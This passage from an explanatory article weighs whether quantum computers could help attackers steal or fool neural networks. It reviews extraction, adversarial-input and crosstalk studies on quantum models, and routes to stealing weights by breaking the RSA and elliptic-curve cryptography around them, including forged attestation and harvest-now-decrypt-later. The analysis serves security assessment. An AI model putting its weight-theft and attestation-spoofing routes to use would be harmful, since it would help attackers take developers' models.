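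Babbush and colleagues expected extra factories to make a machine only 10 to 100 times faster, because other gates and moving data around the chip soon become the bottleneck. A very wide network might allow a greater speedup, but only on a machine far larger than they considered.

Ordinary chips run multiplications in parallel too. Nvidia's A100, the graphics processor (GPU) that Hoefler and colleagues used for comparison, can perform 195 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds per second. At that peak rate, it would finish the image network's arithmetic in about 6 nanoseconds and the language model's in half a millisecond per token. One superposition query in Jordan's algorithm would take 40 minutes, while a GPU would take about 19 microseconds to run the 3,073 classical queries that query replaces.

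### When a square-root speedup pays off

If a quantum search takes M rounds, a classical search takes roughly M² runs. Let t_q be the time for one quantum round and t_c the time for one classical run. The quantum computer finishes first only if M·t_q is less than M²·t_c, which means that M has to exceed t_q/t_c. At the break-even point, both searches take

t_q² / t_c

Babbush and colleagues applied this formula to a simple check that needs only 100 Toffoli gates. Each check would take a quantum computer 17 milliseconds and a single processor core 33 nanoseconds, so they would break even after about 520,000 rounds, or 2.4 hours. But most searches of this kind are easy to divide among processors, and against 3,000 cores the break-even time rises to a year. The quantum computer would probably need thousands of cores itself just to work out which errors to correct.

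For the image network, t_q is 2,400 seconds and t_c is 6 nanoseconds. The quantum computer breaks even with one GPU after about 390 billion rounds, which would take 30 million years. If it could perform 1,000 gates at a time, the break-even time would fall to 30 years, because the formula squares t_q. Against 1,000 GPUs, this faster quantum computer would take 30,000 years to break even.

Grover's algorithm needs about 3.4 billion rounds to find the 64-bit password hidden in the previous section's network. If that network is about the size of the image network, each round takes 40 minutes and the whole search takes 260,000 years. A single GPU that tried one password after another would take about 1,800 years on average, so 1,800 GPUs would take about one year. Extra quantum computers help less than extra GPUs. Dividing the search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster,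 because each has a hundredth of the candidates but still needs a tenth of the rounds. Each one also has to keep its superposition intact for its entire search, because an uncorrected error in the last round is as damaging as one in the first.

Hoefler and colleagues asked how much work each check could involve if the quantum computer had to overtake a single classical chip within about two weeks. They assumed a very good quantum computer, with 10,000 logical qubits that could all perform gates at once, and ignored the overhead of erasure.

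| Speedup | Most 16-bit multiply-adds per check |
|---|---|
| Quadratic, as with Grover's algorithm | 0.2 |
| Cubic | 45,800 |
| Quartic | 2.8 million |

The image network needs 1.2 million multiply-adds per check, six million times the limit for a quadratic speedup. A quartic speedup would be enough, but Grover's algorithm can't provide one. Quantum computers compare better when the classical chip has to do its operations strictly in sequence, but Hoefler and colleagues found that even then a check could contain only a few thousand 16-bit operations. That case also fits neural networks poorly, because they run unusually well on parallel chips.

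Faster quantum hardware would help, but it would have to be far faster than today's. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), current quantum technology is unlikely to perform elementary operations faster than classical computers, so any quantum advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

### Loading the weights

The estimates for known weights assume that the ordinary computer controlling the quantum one builds the weights into its sequence of gates, so no qubits have to store them. A quantum memory, or QRAM, is needed when the superposition determines which number to read. For example, some large language models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Different prompts in a superposition would use different sub-networks, so the circuit would have to run all of them or fetch the right weights from QRAM.

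An ordinary memory chip directs each request to one cell. Jaques and Rattew (2023) explain in *QRAM* that a quantum memory has to act on every cell, because the request may be a superposition of all the addresses. Gidney's table-lookup circuit uses 57 Toffoli gates for 64 entries, and Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also count about one gate per entry in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* At 10 microseconds per gate, one lookup among the image network's weights would take 12 seconds, and one among 10¹¹ weights would take nearly 12 days.

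Many papers on quantum algorithms assume that reading the memory takes almost no time. *Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) describes this as standard practice and justifies it with "bucket-brigade" designs, which send the request through a tree of switches and do much of the work in parallel.

Jaques and Rattew object that parallel work still needs hardware. If a classical controller has to act on every part of the memory, a large memory needs a huge number of small processors, which could often solve the original problem just as fast by themselves. A passive memory would handle each request without outside control, but nothing could correct errors along the way, so every component would have to be almost free of noise. It would also work on physical qubits, while the rest of the computer works on logical ones. They conclude that a passive memory that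 uses few resources and scales to large sizes is unlikely with existing proposals, although small lookup tables remain useful, for instance to reduce the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm.

Even without superposed addresses, moving data into a quantum computer is slow. Hoefler and colleagues put the rate for their imagined machine at one gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of the GPU's. Copying 10¹¹ 8-bit weights at that rate would take about 13 minutes. That is short compared with six years of arithmetic, but the GPU would have produced over a million tokens in that time.

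### Proposals for faster quantum inference

Some researchers hope to avoid most of the arithmetic by storing numbers as amplitudes. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, enough for one colour channel of a 32 × 32 picture, and a single gate can change all of them. Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* to design a quantum version of a multilayer network that needs no measurements between layers, which they describe as the first of its kind. If a quantum memory holds both the picture and the weights, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the picture's size.

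That power depends on the number of layers. For k blocks of layers and a permitted error of ε, the main factor in the running time is

log(√N/ε)^(2k+1)

where N is the number of pixels. With 1,024 pixels and an error of 1 per cent, the factor is about 200,000 for two blocks and 10¹⁸ for eight. A quantum gate does the same thing to a state whatever its amplitudes are, while a network's activation functions treat large and small values differently. The algorithm gets around this by using several copies of each layer's input, and the copies multiply from layer to layer. Rattew and colleagues suspect that no general method can avoid this growth, and they recommend quantum computers for wide, shallow networks.

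They also prove speedups that rely less on quantum memory. If only the weights are in quantum memory, the speedup is quartic, and with no quantum memory at all it is quadratic. Both results apply to shallow networks with a special design that multiplies the outputs of two branches together. By Hoefler and colleagues' reckoning, a quadratic speedup is too small to be useful, and the quartic one depends on the kind of memory that Jaques and Rattew doubt anyone can build. (Arthur Rattew is an author of both papers. The later one cites a 2025 proposal by Dalzell and colleagues as a promising answer to many of the objections.)

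Even if the memory existed, the design wouldn't help much with the attacks described earlier. Grover's algorithm needs a superposition of many pictures, but this design's superposition is over the pixels of one picture. The circuit is also different for each input, so a search would have to prepare all those circuits in superposition as well. Each run also returns a single random label, drawn according to the network's scores, instead of the scores.

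### Compared with breaking encryption

Shor's algorithm avoids most of this overhead. Its input is a single number of a few hundred or a few thousand bits. Its speedup is exponential, so slow gates matter much less. Gidney estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number takes about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, Guang and colleagues start from a recent design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates.

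| Task | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|
| Finding one 256-bit elliptic-curve key | 39 million |
| Running the image network once | 240 million |
| Factoring one 2,048-bit RSA number | 6.5 billion |
| Processing one token with the language model | 20 trillion |
| Finding the 64-bit password with Grover's algorithm | 8 × 10¹⁷ |

A single token therefore takes as many gates as factoring about 3,000 RSA numbers. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) puts cryptography in the largest of its three size ranges, for uses that need between 10⁹ and 10¹² quantum operations. The token would need 20 times the top of that range.

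Guang and colleagues measure how demanding a run is by multiplying its logical qubits by its Toffoli gates, since an error can affect any qubit at any step. By this measure, one run of the image network is about 300 times as demanding as the elliptic-curve attack. They also show how to split the elliptic-curve attack into 102 shorter runs, each of which has 11.9 million Toffoli gates and reveals part of the key. The largest run is then about a quarter as demanding as the undivided attack, but the total work increases.

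*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. The 2025 estimate is Gidney's, for a calculation that takes less than a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million qubits and eight hours. Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware, so later estimates use different assumptions.

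*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) replaces the surface code with quantum LDPC codes, which pack logical qubits more densely. Its design needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits to factor the number in a month, or 400,000 to do it in a day. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that 22,593 qubits could do it in 3.14 days. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, a superconducting type that rarely flips between 0 and 1. Their estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without such a flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit went only an hour without one, the computation would need about 45,000 qubits.

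Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could find an elliptic-curve key in minutes. They kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that circuits of the stated size exist. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) compares their result with the previous best design, which needed around 200 million Toffoli gates. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the same attack would take up to 30,000 cat qubits and about an hour. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the lowest qubit count, although atoms are much slower than superconducting circuits.

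### The machines of late 2026

Existing machines are far from able to run any of these calculations. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a computation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would have taken supercomputers years. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on logical circuits that the leading classical simulation methods could not do and whose result they could trust (IBM, 2026).

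Logical qubit counts can mislead, because some codes protect much better than others. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on only 80 atoms, but its code only detects errors, according to Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026). A code that small can't correct them, so the machine has to discard any run in which it finds one. Atom Computing has gone further with neutral atoms by correcting errors over several rounds, and its logical error rate fell as it added physical qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026).

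The best error rate so far comes from Quantinuum's Helios processor. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, gives its logical failure rate as 0.0005 per cent. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* puts this at about one error in 200,000 rounds of checking, for a single logical qubit that was made from 73 physical ones and stored information without calculating. Gidney's RSA estimate requires no more than one error in 10¹⁵ rounds, a rate five billion times lower, on about 1,400 logical qubits calculating for 12 hours at a stretch. One 40-minute run of the image network would need a similar error rate on about 74,000 logical qubits.

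## What experiments have shown so far

No existing quantum computer could run the attacks described above on a useful network. Researchers have published a number of experiments with names like "quantum model extraction", but most of them study how to steal quantum neural networks, and the attacker mostly uses ordinary machine learning.

A quantum neural network encodes its input in a few qubits, applies gates with trained rotation angles, which serve as its weights, and measures the qubits to get a label. The circuits in these experiments have at most eight qubits. A four-qubit state has only 16 amplitudes, so a laptop can calculate exactly what such a circuit should output. A real quantum computer's output differs from that result only because of noise.

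### Copying circuits from their answers

In *QuantumLeak*, Fu and colleagues attacked a four-qubit circuit with two trainable layers, running on IBM's 27-qubit Auckland machine. The circuit sorted pictures into two classes, such as handwritten zeros and ones, after the researchers had reduced each picture to eight numbers. They sent it 6,000 pictures, three times each over a day, and trained copies on its answers.

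Noise made many of those answers wrong. To reduce its effect, Fu and colleagues trained several copies on random samples of the data and combined their predictions by vote. They also used a loss function that limits the influence of wildly wrong answers. Both techniques are standard classical ones, and a classical optimiser adjusted the copies' angles. They compared their method with CloudLeak, a 2020 method for copying classical models.

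| Task | Victim's accuracy on the real machine | CloudLeak copy | QuantumLeak copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 86.18% | 79.40% | 86.75% | 7.35 |
| Digits 2 and 3 | 81.44% | 76.5% | 81.49% | 4.99 |
| T-shirts and trousers | 75.47% | 70.1% | 75.67% | 5.57 |
| Pullovers and dresses | 76.05% | 69.2% | 75.84% | 6.64 |

The claimed improvement of "4.99% to 7.35%" is therefore in percentage points. Three of the four copies scored slightly higher than the victim, but with only 500 test pictures, chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 80 per cent by two points. The victim was also weak, since a simple linear classifier on an ordinary computer can tell handwritten zeros from ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

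QuantumLeak's advantage over CloudLeak has not held steady in later tests. In *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching*, Fu and Chen (2024) tried QuantumLeak with half as many pictures and five rounds of queries instead of three. They used IBM's 127-qubit Quebec machine, where the error rate of one type of gate varied by 31 per cent within a day. In a preliminary test, QuantumLeak beat CloudLeak by less than 2.5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, in which a new method beat CloudLeak by at least 6.5 per cent on every task and QuantumLeak by at most 3.7 per cent. If these are all percentage points, QuantumLeak must have beaten CloudLeak by at least 2.8 points on every task, and by at least 6.4 points on the task where the new method beat QuantumLeak by only 0.1.

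The new method, split co-teaching, first sorts the pictures by whether the model's answers for them stayed stable or changed from round to round. Two copies of the model then train side by side, and each picks the pictures it fits best for the other to learn from. The method discards more of the unstable pictures than of the stable ones. Classical networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, which makes wrong labels easy to spot early in training. Fu and Chen found no such separation in quantum circuits, so they sorted the pictures by stability first.

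Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CopyQNN*, cut the number of answers the attacker needs from 18,000 to 200. They report an average improvement over QuantumLeak of 8.73 per cent, which again means percentage points. Their copies averaged about 79.0 per cent accuracy and QuantumLeak's 70.3. But QuantumLeak did worse here than a baseline with no special method, which averaged 74.1 per cent, and CopyQNN beat that baseline by only about five points.

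All three papers come from the same group at Indiana University. QuantumLeak beat a simpler method by five to seven points in the first paper and by apparently anywhere from under 2.5 to over six points in the second, but it did worse than the simpler method in the third. The results most likely differ because they depend heavily on the machine's noise and on how many answers the attacker collects. The papers compare ways of training on bad data, and none of them shows a quantum computer helping the attacker reverse-engineer a network.

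In *Evaluating Efficacy of Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses on Quantum Neural Networks*, Kundu, Kundu and Ghosh (2024) at Pennsylvania State University simulated noisy four-qubit circuits, each followed by a small classical layer, without using quantum hardware. They trained both the target models and the copies on a laptop-class Intel processor. On four classes of handwritten digit, the target model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. A copy trained on the target's full list of probabilities reached 88.0 per cent, and one trained on its labels alone reached 72.6 per cent. As a defence, they sent queries to randomly chosen simulated devices so that the devices' different errors would confuse an attacker. This changed the outputs by up to about 16 per cent but barely harmed the copies.

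*Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks on quantum models, notes that researchers have studied query-based attacks less than attacks with full access, and have often tested them only in simulation.

### Recovering angles from a compiled circuit

A second Penn State study, Ghosh and Ghosh's *The Quantum Imitation Game*, comes closer to recovering weights, but its attacker already has them in another form. The study assumes that a dishonest cloud provider holds the compiled version of a customer's trained circuit. Compiling rewrites each rotation as a sequence of the few gates the hardware supports, and merges neighbouring rotations where it can. The provider could run or sell the compiled circuit as it is, but recovering the original form would let it adapt the circuit to other hardware, train it further or remove a watermark.

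Ghosh and Ghosh matched patterns of compiled gates against a lookup table to find the type of each original rotation. They then tried angles between −π and π in fixed steps, compiled each guess and kept the one that matched best. On a desktop Intel processor, steps of 0.1 took 51 seconds for a one-qubit classifier and left an average error of 0.059 radians. Steps of 0.001 reduced the error to 0.0005 but took almost ten days.

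For the largest circuit, which had eight qubits and 48 angles, the average error was 0.17 radians, and the recovered classifier lost 7.6 per cent of its accuracy. Time was the main obstacle for deeper circuits. Recovering a four-qubit classifier took about four hours with one layer, nine days with four layers and more than 115 days with sixteen.

Much of that time looks avoidable. Any sequence of rotations of a single qubit amounts to one rotation, and textbook formulas convert it into three angles without a search. No method can recover how the customer originally divided a rotation that the compiler has merged. The one-qubit classifier started with four angles and the recovered version had three, but both behaved the same. This ambiguity is of the same kind as rescaling a ReLU unit, and it doesn't hinder the thief.

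An ordinary neural network has no quantum circuit to decompile, so none of this carries over to one.

### Disturbing a neighbour's circuit

In *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which the attacker's own qubits acted on the victim. They used a trapped-ion computer whose qubits sit in a row. A laser aimed at one ion spills slightly onto its neighbours, so rotating one qubit also rotates the next by about 1 per cent as much. An attacker who shares the machine could use this to slightly change the victim's rotation angles, as if the input had been altered.

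One study tested an attack on a four-qubit network with 96 trainable parameters that sorted small pictures into four shapes. The attack aimed to identify the network's design from the power consumption of the control electronics. The researchers had no real power readings, so they simulated them. They compared the simulated trace with those of 24 candidate designs, including the correct one, and easily identified the match.

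The researchers planned the interference using the victim network's weights and a classical simulation. In simulation, they found workable attacks on 338 of 885 pictures, and they ran 50 of these on the real machine. The network classified 32 of the 50 pictures correctly without interference, 28 with directly altered inputs, and 34 under the interference attack, so the interference did not lower its accuracy.

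Brügmann and colleagues still call the approximation successful, because the outputs under interference were closer to those for altered inputs (an average difference of 0.124) than to those for clean inputs (0.127). By the same measure, the real machine's clean outputs differed from the simulator's by 0.31, so ordinary noise was much larger than the effect. A provider can also prevent this attack by never running two customers' circuits at once.

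*Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022) also reports an attack on quantum data. The input was a quantum state, which no classical network could take as input. The researchers added a small disturbance to each qubit while preparing it, so that a quantum classifier would put the state in the wrong class.

### Annealers that search for adversarial inputs

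The closest published case to a quantum attack on an ordinary neural network seems to be a search for adversarial inputs on a quantum annealer, a special-purpose machine that can't run Shor's or Grover's algorithm. The user writes a problem as a formula in many yes-or-no variables, called an energy. The machine's qubits then settle towards a combination of values with low energy, though it may not be the lowest.

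*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) applied this to classical networks whose weights and unit outputs can each take only two values. Such networks suit cheap, low-power chips. The search looks for the fewest pixel flips that change the label the network gives a handwritten digit, and it needs the network's weights.

The energy has to include every unit in the network. Take a unit with three inputs, q₁, q₂ and q₃, that outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. Its output y must satisfy

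2y + a = q₁ + q₂ + q₃

where a is an extra variable that is 0 or 1. If two inputs are 1, the right-hand side is 2, and only y = 1 with a = 0 fits. The squared difference between the two sides is a penalty that is zero when the unit has the right output and positive otherwise. (A negative weight just swaps 0 and 1 for that input.) The full energy adds up the penalties for all the units, a penalty for keeping the original label, and the number of flipped pixels. A combination with no penalties is an adversarial input.

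Singh and colleagues solved most of these problems on ordinary computers, using simulated annealing and another classical method, the free energy machine. They also ran the formulation on a D-Wave quantum annealer and on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, which is a conventional chip, not a quantum one. The Fujitsu chip did better. One likely reason is that squaring the difference links every pair of variables in a unit. A unit with 127 inputs needs seven more variables for its output and the extras, which makes 8,911 pairs. Each qubit in a quantum annealer connects directly to only a few others, so the machine needs many qubits to represent a single variable.

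An unreliable annealer could still be useful to an attacker, because running the network once shows whether a proposed input works. But if the annealer finds no adversarial input, that doesn't prove the network is safe, since it might have missed one. This is therefore one of the few settings where a fast but unreliable quantum machine could in principle help an attacker more than a defender, though the experiment gives no sign of this yet.

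Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, worked with a larger and more ordinary network, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units, and ten outputs. Their target hardware is the coherent Ising machine, which uses pulses of light to search for low energies. They extend the hybrid approach of Franco and colleagues, in which a classical computer supplies constraints and a quantum device picks which units are on. Li, Liu and colleagues choose between a ReLU unit's two straight pieces with one yes-or-no variable, where a common encoding uses two.

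The reported speedup of up to 13.41 times measures the benefit of the paper's stronger constraints over standard ones, not a quantum speedup. The paper also proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the number of rounds between the two computers grows only polynomially with the size of a shallow network. But the exponent rises with the number of inputs, and for these images it would be at least 785.

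A D-Wave machine has also been used to help protect a classifier, as *Defence against adversarial attacks using classical and quantum-enhanced Boltzmann machines* (2020) describes.

### Whether quantum models resist attack

West and Erfani (2023), of the University of Melbourne, argue in *Using quantum computing to protect AI from attack* that quantum computing could protect machine learning from adversarial inputs, which exploit the features a model relies on. A typical large quantum model uses features that a classical computer can't calculate, so an attacker with only classical computers can't see what to exploit. West and Erfani also suggest running a classical and a quantum model side by side. The two should normally agree, so a disagreement could be a sign of attack.

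West and Erfani limit the claim to attackers with "only classical computing resources". The claimed protection does not hold against someone with a quantum computer, who could train a similar model, work out which input changes affect it most and try them on the target.

The claim also depends on the quantum model being too large to simulate, and no experiment described above used one that large. Brügmann and colleagues simulated the four-qubit model they were attacking on a classical computer and, with no hardware limits on which inputs they could change, found adversarial inputs for 840 of 1,000 pictures. They add that later work on data encoding and stronger defences found limits to the supposed robustness advantage of quantum models.

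When attacks made on classical models fail against quantum ones, the cause may simply be that the quantum models receive less detailed input. *Drastic Circuit Depth Reductions with Preserved Adversarial Robustness by Approximate Encoding* (2023) considers quantum classifiers that receive only a rough version of each picture, because loading it exactly takes too many gates. Such a classifier can't use the fine details that a model trained on exact pictures depends on, and those are the details the attacker has altered. Blurring the input of a classical network might give some of the same protection. However, *Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* (2026) cites studies in which attacks made on classical models also worked against quantum ones.

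Reversing the Melbourne argument gives no reason to fear quantum attacks on ordinary networks. A classical computer can calculate every feature of an ordinary network by running it, so a quantum attacker would find no feature that a classical attacker with the weights could not.

### What a convincing demonstration would need

The target would have to be an ordinary trained network whose weights the attackers had never seen. They would send it classical queries and get back answers no more precise than those a real service gives. If they needed superposition queries or quantum example states, they would have to explain who prepared them, since whoever did so would normally have the weights already.

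Researchers would also have to show that the quantum computer made a difference. The simplest test is to replace it with an ordinary program and repeat the attack with the same number of queries and the same running time. Simulated annealing could replace an annealer, and a classical generator of similar size could replace a quantum generative model that proposed adversarial inputs. Membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) would need the same test. *QuantumLeak* lacks an obvious comparison with a small classical network trained on the same 18,000 answers.

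How often a copy agrees with the victim on new inputs, including the ones the victim gets wrong, is a better measure of copying than accuracy. A copy can be as accurate as the victim because both have learned an easy task, and *QuantumLeak*'s copies might have done just as well with correct labels from a public dataset. For extraction, the better measure is the error in the recovered weights, after allowing for reordering and rescaling. Quantum attacks should be compared with the best published classical attack. For weights, that means the crease-following methods that have already recovered 100,000 of them in under an hour.

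Today's quantum computers are too small and noisy to outperform classical computers on speed, but they could test the theory by counting queries. One team could build a small network into a quantum circuit, and a second team could use Jordan's algorithm to find the network's slopes without seeing the gates. A classical attacker needs three queries for a network with two inputs and seventeen for one with sixteen, while the ideal quantum algorithm needs one in both cases. Repeating the test at several sizes would show how much of this reduction in queries remains on noisy hardware. It would not show a threat to commercial networks, because the second team could succeed only if the first accepted superposition queries.

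## Stealing the weights by breaking the encryption around them

An attacker who decrypts a file of weights gets an exact copy of the network without querying it, no matter how many layers the network has or how precise its answers are. This is also the main way Shor's algorithm threatens ordinary AI models, because the systems that move and check weights mostly rely on the same RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as the rest of the internet.

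### Following a file of weights

Suppose a company encrypts the file holding a model's weights with AES, a symmetric cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. A key-management service then encrypts that key with a master key. If the master key is also an AES key, as it is by default at some large cloud providers, the stored file's security doesn't depend on factoring or discrete logarithms, the problems Shor's algorithm solves. Other systems encrypt the file's key with RSA. Someone who had copied both the encrypted file and its RSA-encrypted key could then use Shor's algorithm to recover the file's key and decrypt the weights.

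Next, the company sends the file to the data centres that will run the model. The sending and receiving machines need a fresh AES key for the transfer, and they have to agree on it over a line that someone may be tapping. The earlier example of discrete logarithms, which used the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 11, can also illustrate how they do this.

1. The sender secretly picks 3 and transmits 8, the remainder of 2³.
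2. The receiver secretly picks 9 and transmits 6, the remainder of 2⁹.
3. The sender raises the 6 to the power 3 and gets remainder 7. The receiver raises the 8 to the power 9 and also gets 7, which becomes their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 6. To get the key, they have to work out that 8 is the third power of 2, which means computing a discrete logarithm. Shor's algorithm solves this problem for numbers hundreds of digits long. Most systems now use points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, which allows shorter numbers, but Shor's algorithm works on elliptic curves too. X25519, a key exchange on a 256-bit curve, is a very common choice.

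The receiving machine also checks a digital signature, so that it doesn't agree on a key with an impostor. Many developers also sign the model file so that whoever loads it can tell whether anyone has altered it. Forging the file's signature would let an attacker swap in a different network, such as one with a backdoor, but it wouldn't reveal any weights.

The last step is loading the weights into a processor. Some processors use confidential computing, which keeps their working memory encrypted so that even the data centre's staff can't read it. Before the key-management service releases the file's key, the processor has to prove that it is genuine by signing a report on the software it is running, a process called attestation. For these signatures, Intel has used the 256-bit elliptic curve P-256, and AMD and Nvidia have used the larger P-384. An attacker could use Shor's algorithm to calculate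 the signing key from the public key and make an ordinary computer pose as a protected one. The service would then release the key to the weights. The data centre's operators are best placed to try this.

| Step | Usual cryptography | What a large quantum computer would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the file | AES | Nothing practical, unless RSA protects the AES key |
| Agreeing on a key for the transfer | Elliptic curves, increasingly combined with a post-quantum method | Finding the key, even from an old recording, if elliptic curves are the only protection |
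| The transfer itself | AES or a similar cipher | Nothing practical without the key |
| Signing the model file | RSA or elliptic curves | Passing off an altered file as the original |
| Attestation | Elliptic curves | Making an ordinary computer pose as a protected one |
| Memory of the protected processor | AES | Nothing practical |

AES resists quantum attack because Shor's algorithm has no known use against it and Grover's gives only a square-root speedup. For a 128-bit key, Grover's search takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps. At one step per microsecond, that would take about 460,000 years, and real steps would be much slower. A 256-bit key would take far longer. AI has made some progress, but only against a weakened form of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack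 affects no system in use.

A quantum attacker would therefore leave AES alone and go after the exchange that produced its key.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can record the key exchange and the encrypted file during the transfer, store both, and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Signatures don't have this problem, because forging the signature on a 2026 transfer in 2035 would be too late to affect the transfer.

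A government could afford to record the encrypted traffic. A fibre link that carries 400 gigabits per second can move the one-terabyte file in 20 seconds and 4.3 petabytes in a day. If disks cost $20 per terabyte, storing everything on that link would cost about $86,000 per day, or $32 million per year. The attacker could save most of that by working out when the weights move and recording only then, because a long burst of traffic to a new data centre is noticeable even when encrypted. But the attacker would need access to the right cable, and weights travel mostly between buildings that one company or its cloud provider controls.

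Whether the recording is worth keeping depends on how long its contents stay valuable. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that data are at risk if the time they must stay secret plus the time their owner will take to switch to safer encryption is longer than the time until a capable quantum computer arrives.

In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University notes that predictions vary widely on when, or even if, anyone will build a quantum computer big enough to break current encryption. Governments mostly plan around deadlines between 2030 and 2035, but these aren't forecasts of when such a machine will exist. If a developer finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption in mid-2027 and a capable machine appears at the start of 2030, the newest weights an attacker could decrypt would be two and a half years old.

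A language model's weights could lose much of their value before a quantum computer could decrypt them. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on neural-network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which did about as well on many standard tests. A spy agency that had recorded GPT-4's encrypted weights in transit could by then have downloaded a substitute for free. If the quantum computer arrived in 2035, the weights would be more than seven years old. The equivalent today would be decrypting a file from 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2. People who copy models also seem to want the newest one, as MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model suggests.

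So harvesting is a poor way to steal a commercial model, with some exceptions. A network trained on hospital records may have memorised some of them, in which case its weights stay sensitive for as long as the records do. Some networks stay in use for decades inside vehicles, medical devices or weapons, and anyone with their weights could calculate adversarial inputs for them. A developer might also keep a model secret because it is dangerous. Its weights would still be dangerous years later, although by then published models might well do the same things.

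Customers' conversations are a better target than the weights. A person's account of an illness or a company's legal strategy can stay sensitive for decades, and every message crosses the public internet. Bellovin says the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't care whether someone can read his Amazon purchase history by then. Most chats with an AI model are probably closer to the purchase history, but the provider can't tell in advance which ones will matter. Training data taken from the public web was never secret, but licensed medical or financial records may need protection for the lifetime of the people in them.

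### The weaknesses that AI found

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators and suppliers of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and resists quantum attack. The NSA said it did so because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. At first it was unclear whether this meant the lattice algorithm that Anthropic had published two days earlier. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had meant other weaknesses, which researchers at each company had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that these weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) credits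 the discoveries to the models themselves.

The threat therefore came from AI, not from any advance in quantum computing. Neither company says whether exploiting the weaknesses requires a quantum computer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also declined to say when journalists asked, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

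There are good reasons to think an ordinary computer is enough. The NSA described the new threat as existing "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which suggests that the two are different. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, adds that a new quantum attack would be a significant threat only if someone had also made big progress in building the machines, and no agency mentions any. That argument isn't conclusive, since an algorithm that needed far fewer qubits could make an attack possible sooner without any new hardware. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of criminals, which would fit an expensive classical attack as well as a quantum one.

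Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, also tried to work out which systems are affected. The NSA told operators to look for several methods it doesn't approve, including, for the most common uses, every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. That rules out P-256 and the curve behind X25519, but the NSA still accepts RSA. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

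Bellovin takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has been briefed on the discovery and tells people to assume it concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. His advice may just be cautious, since both need replacing anyway.

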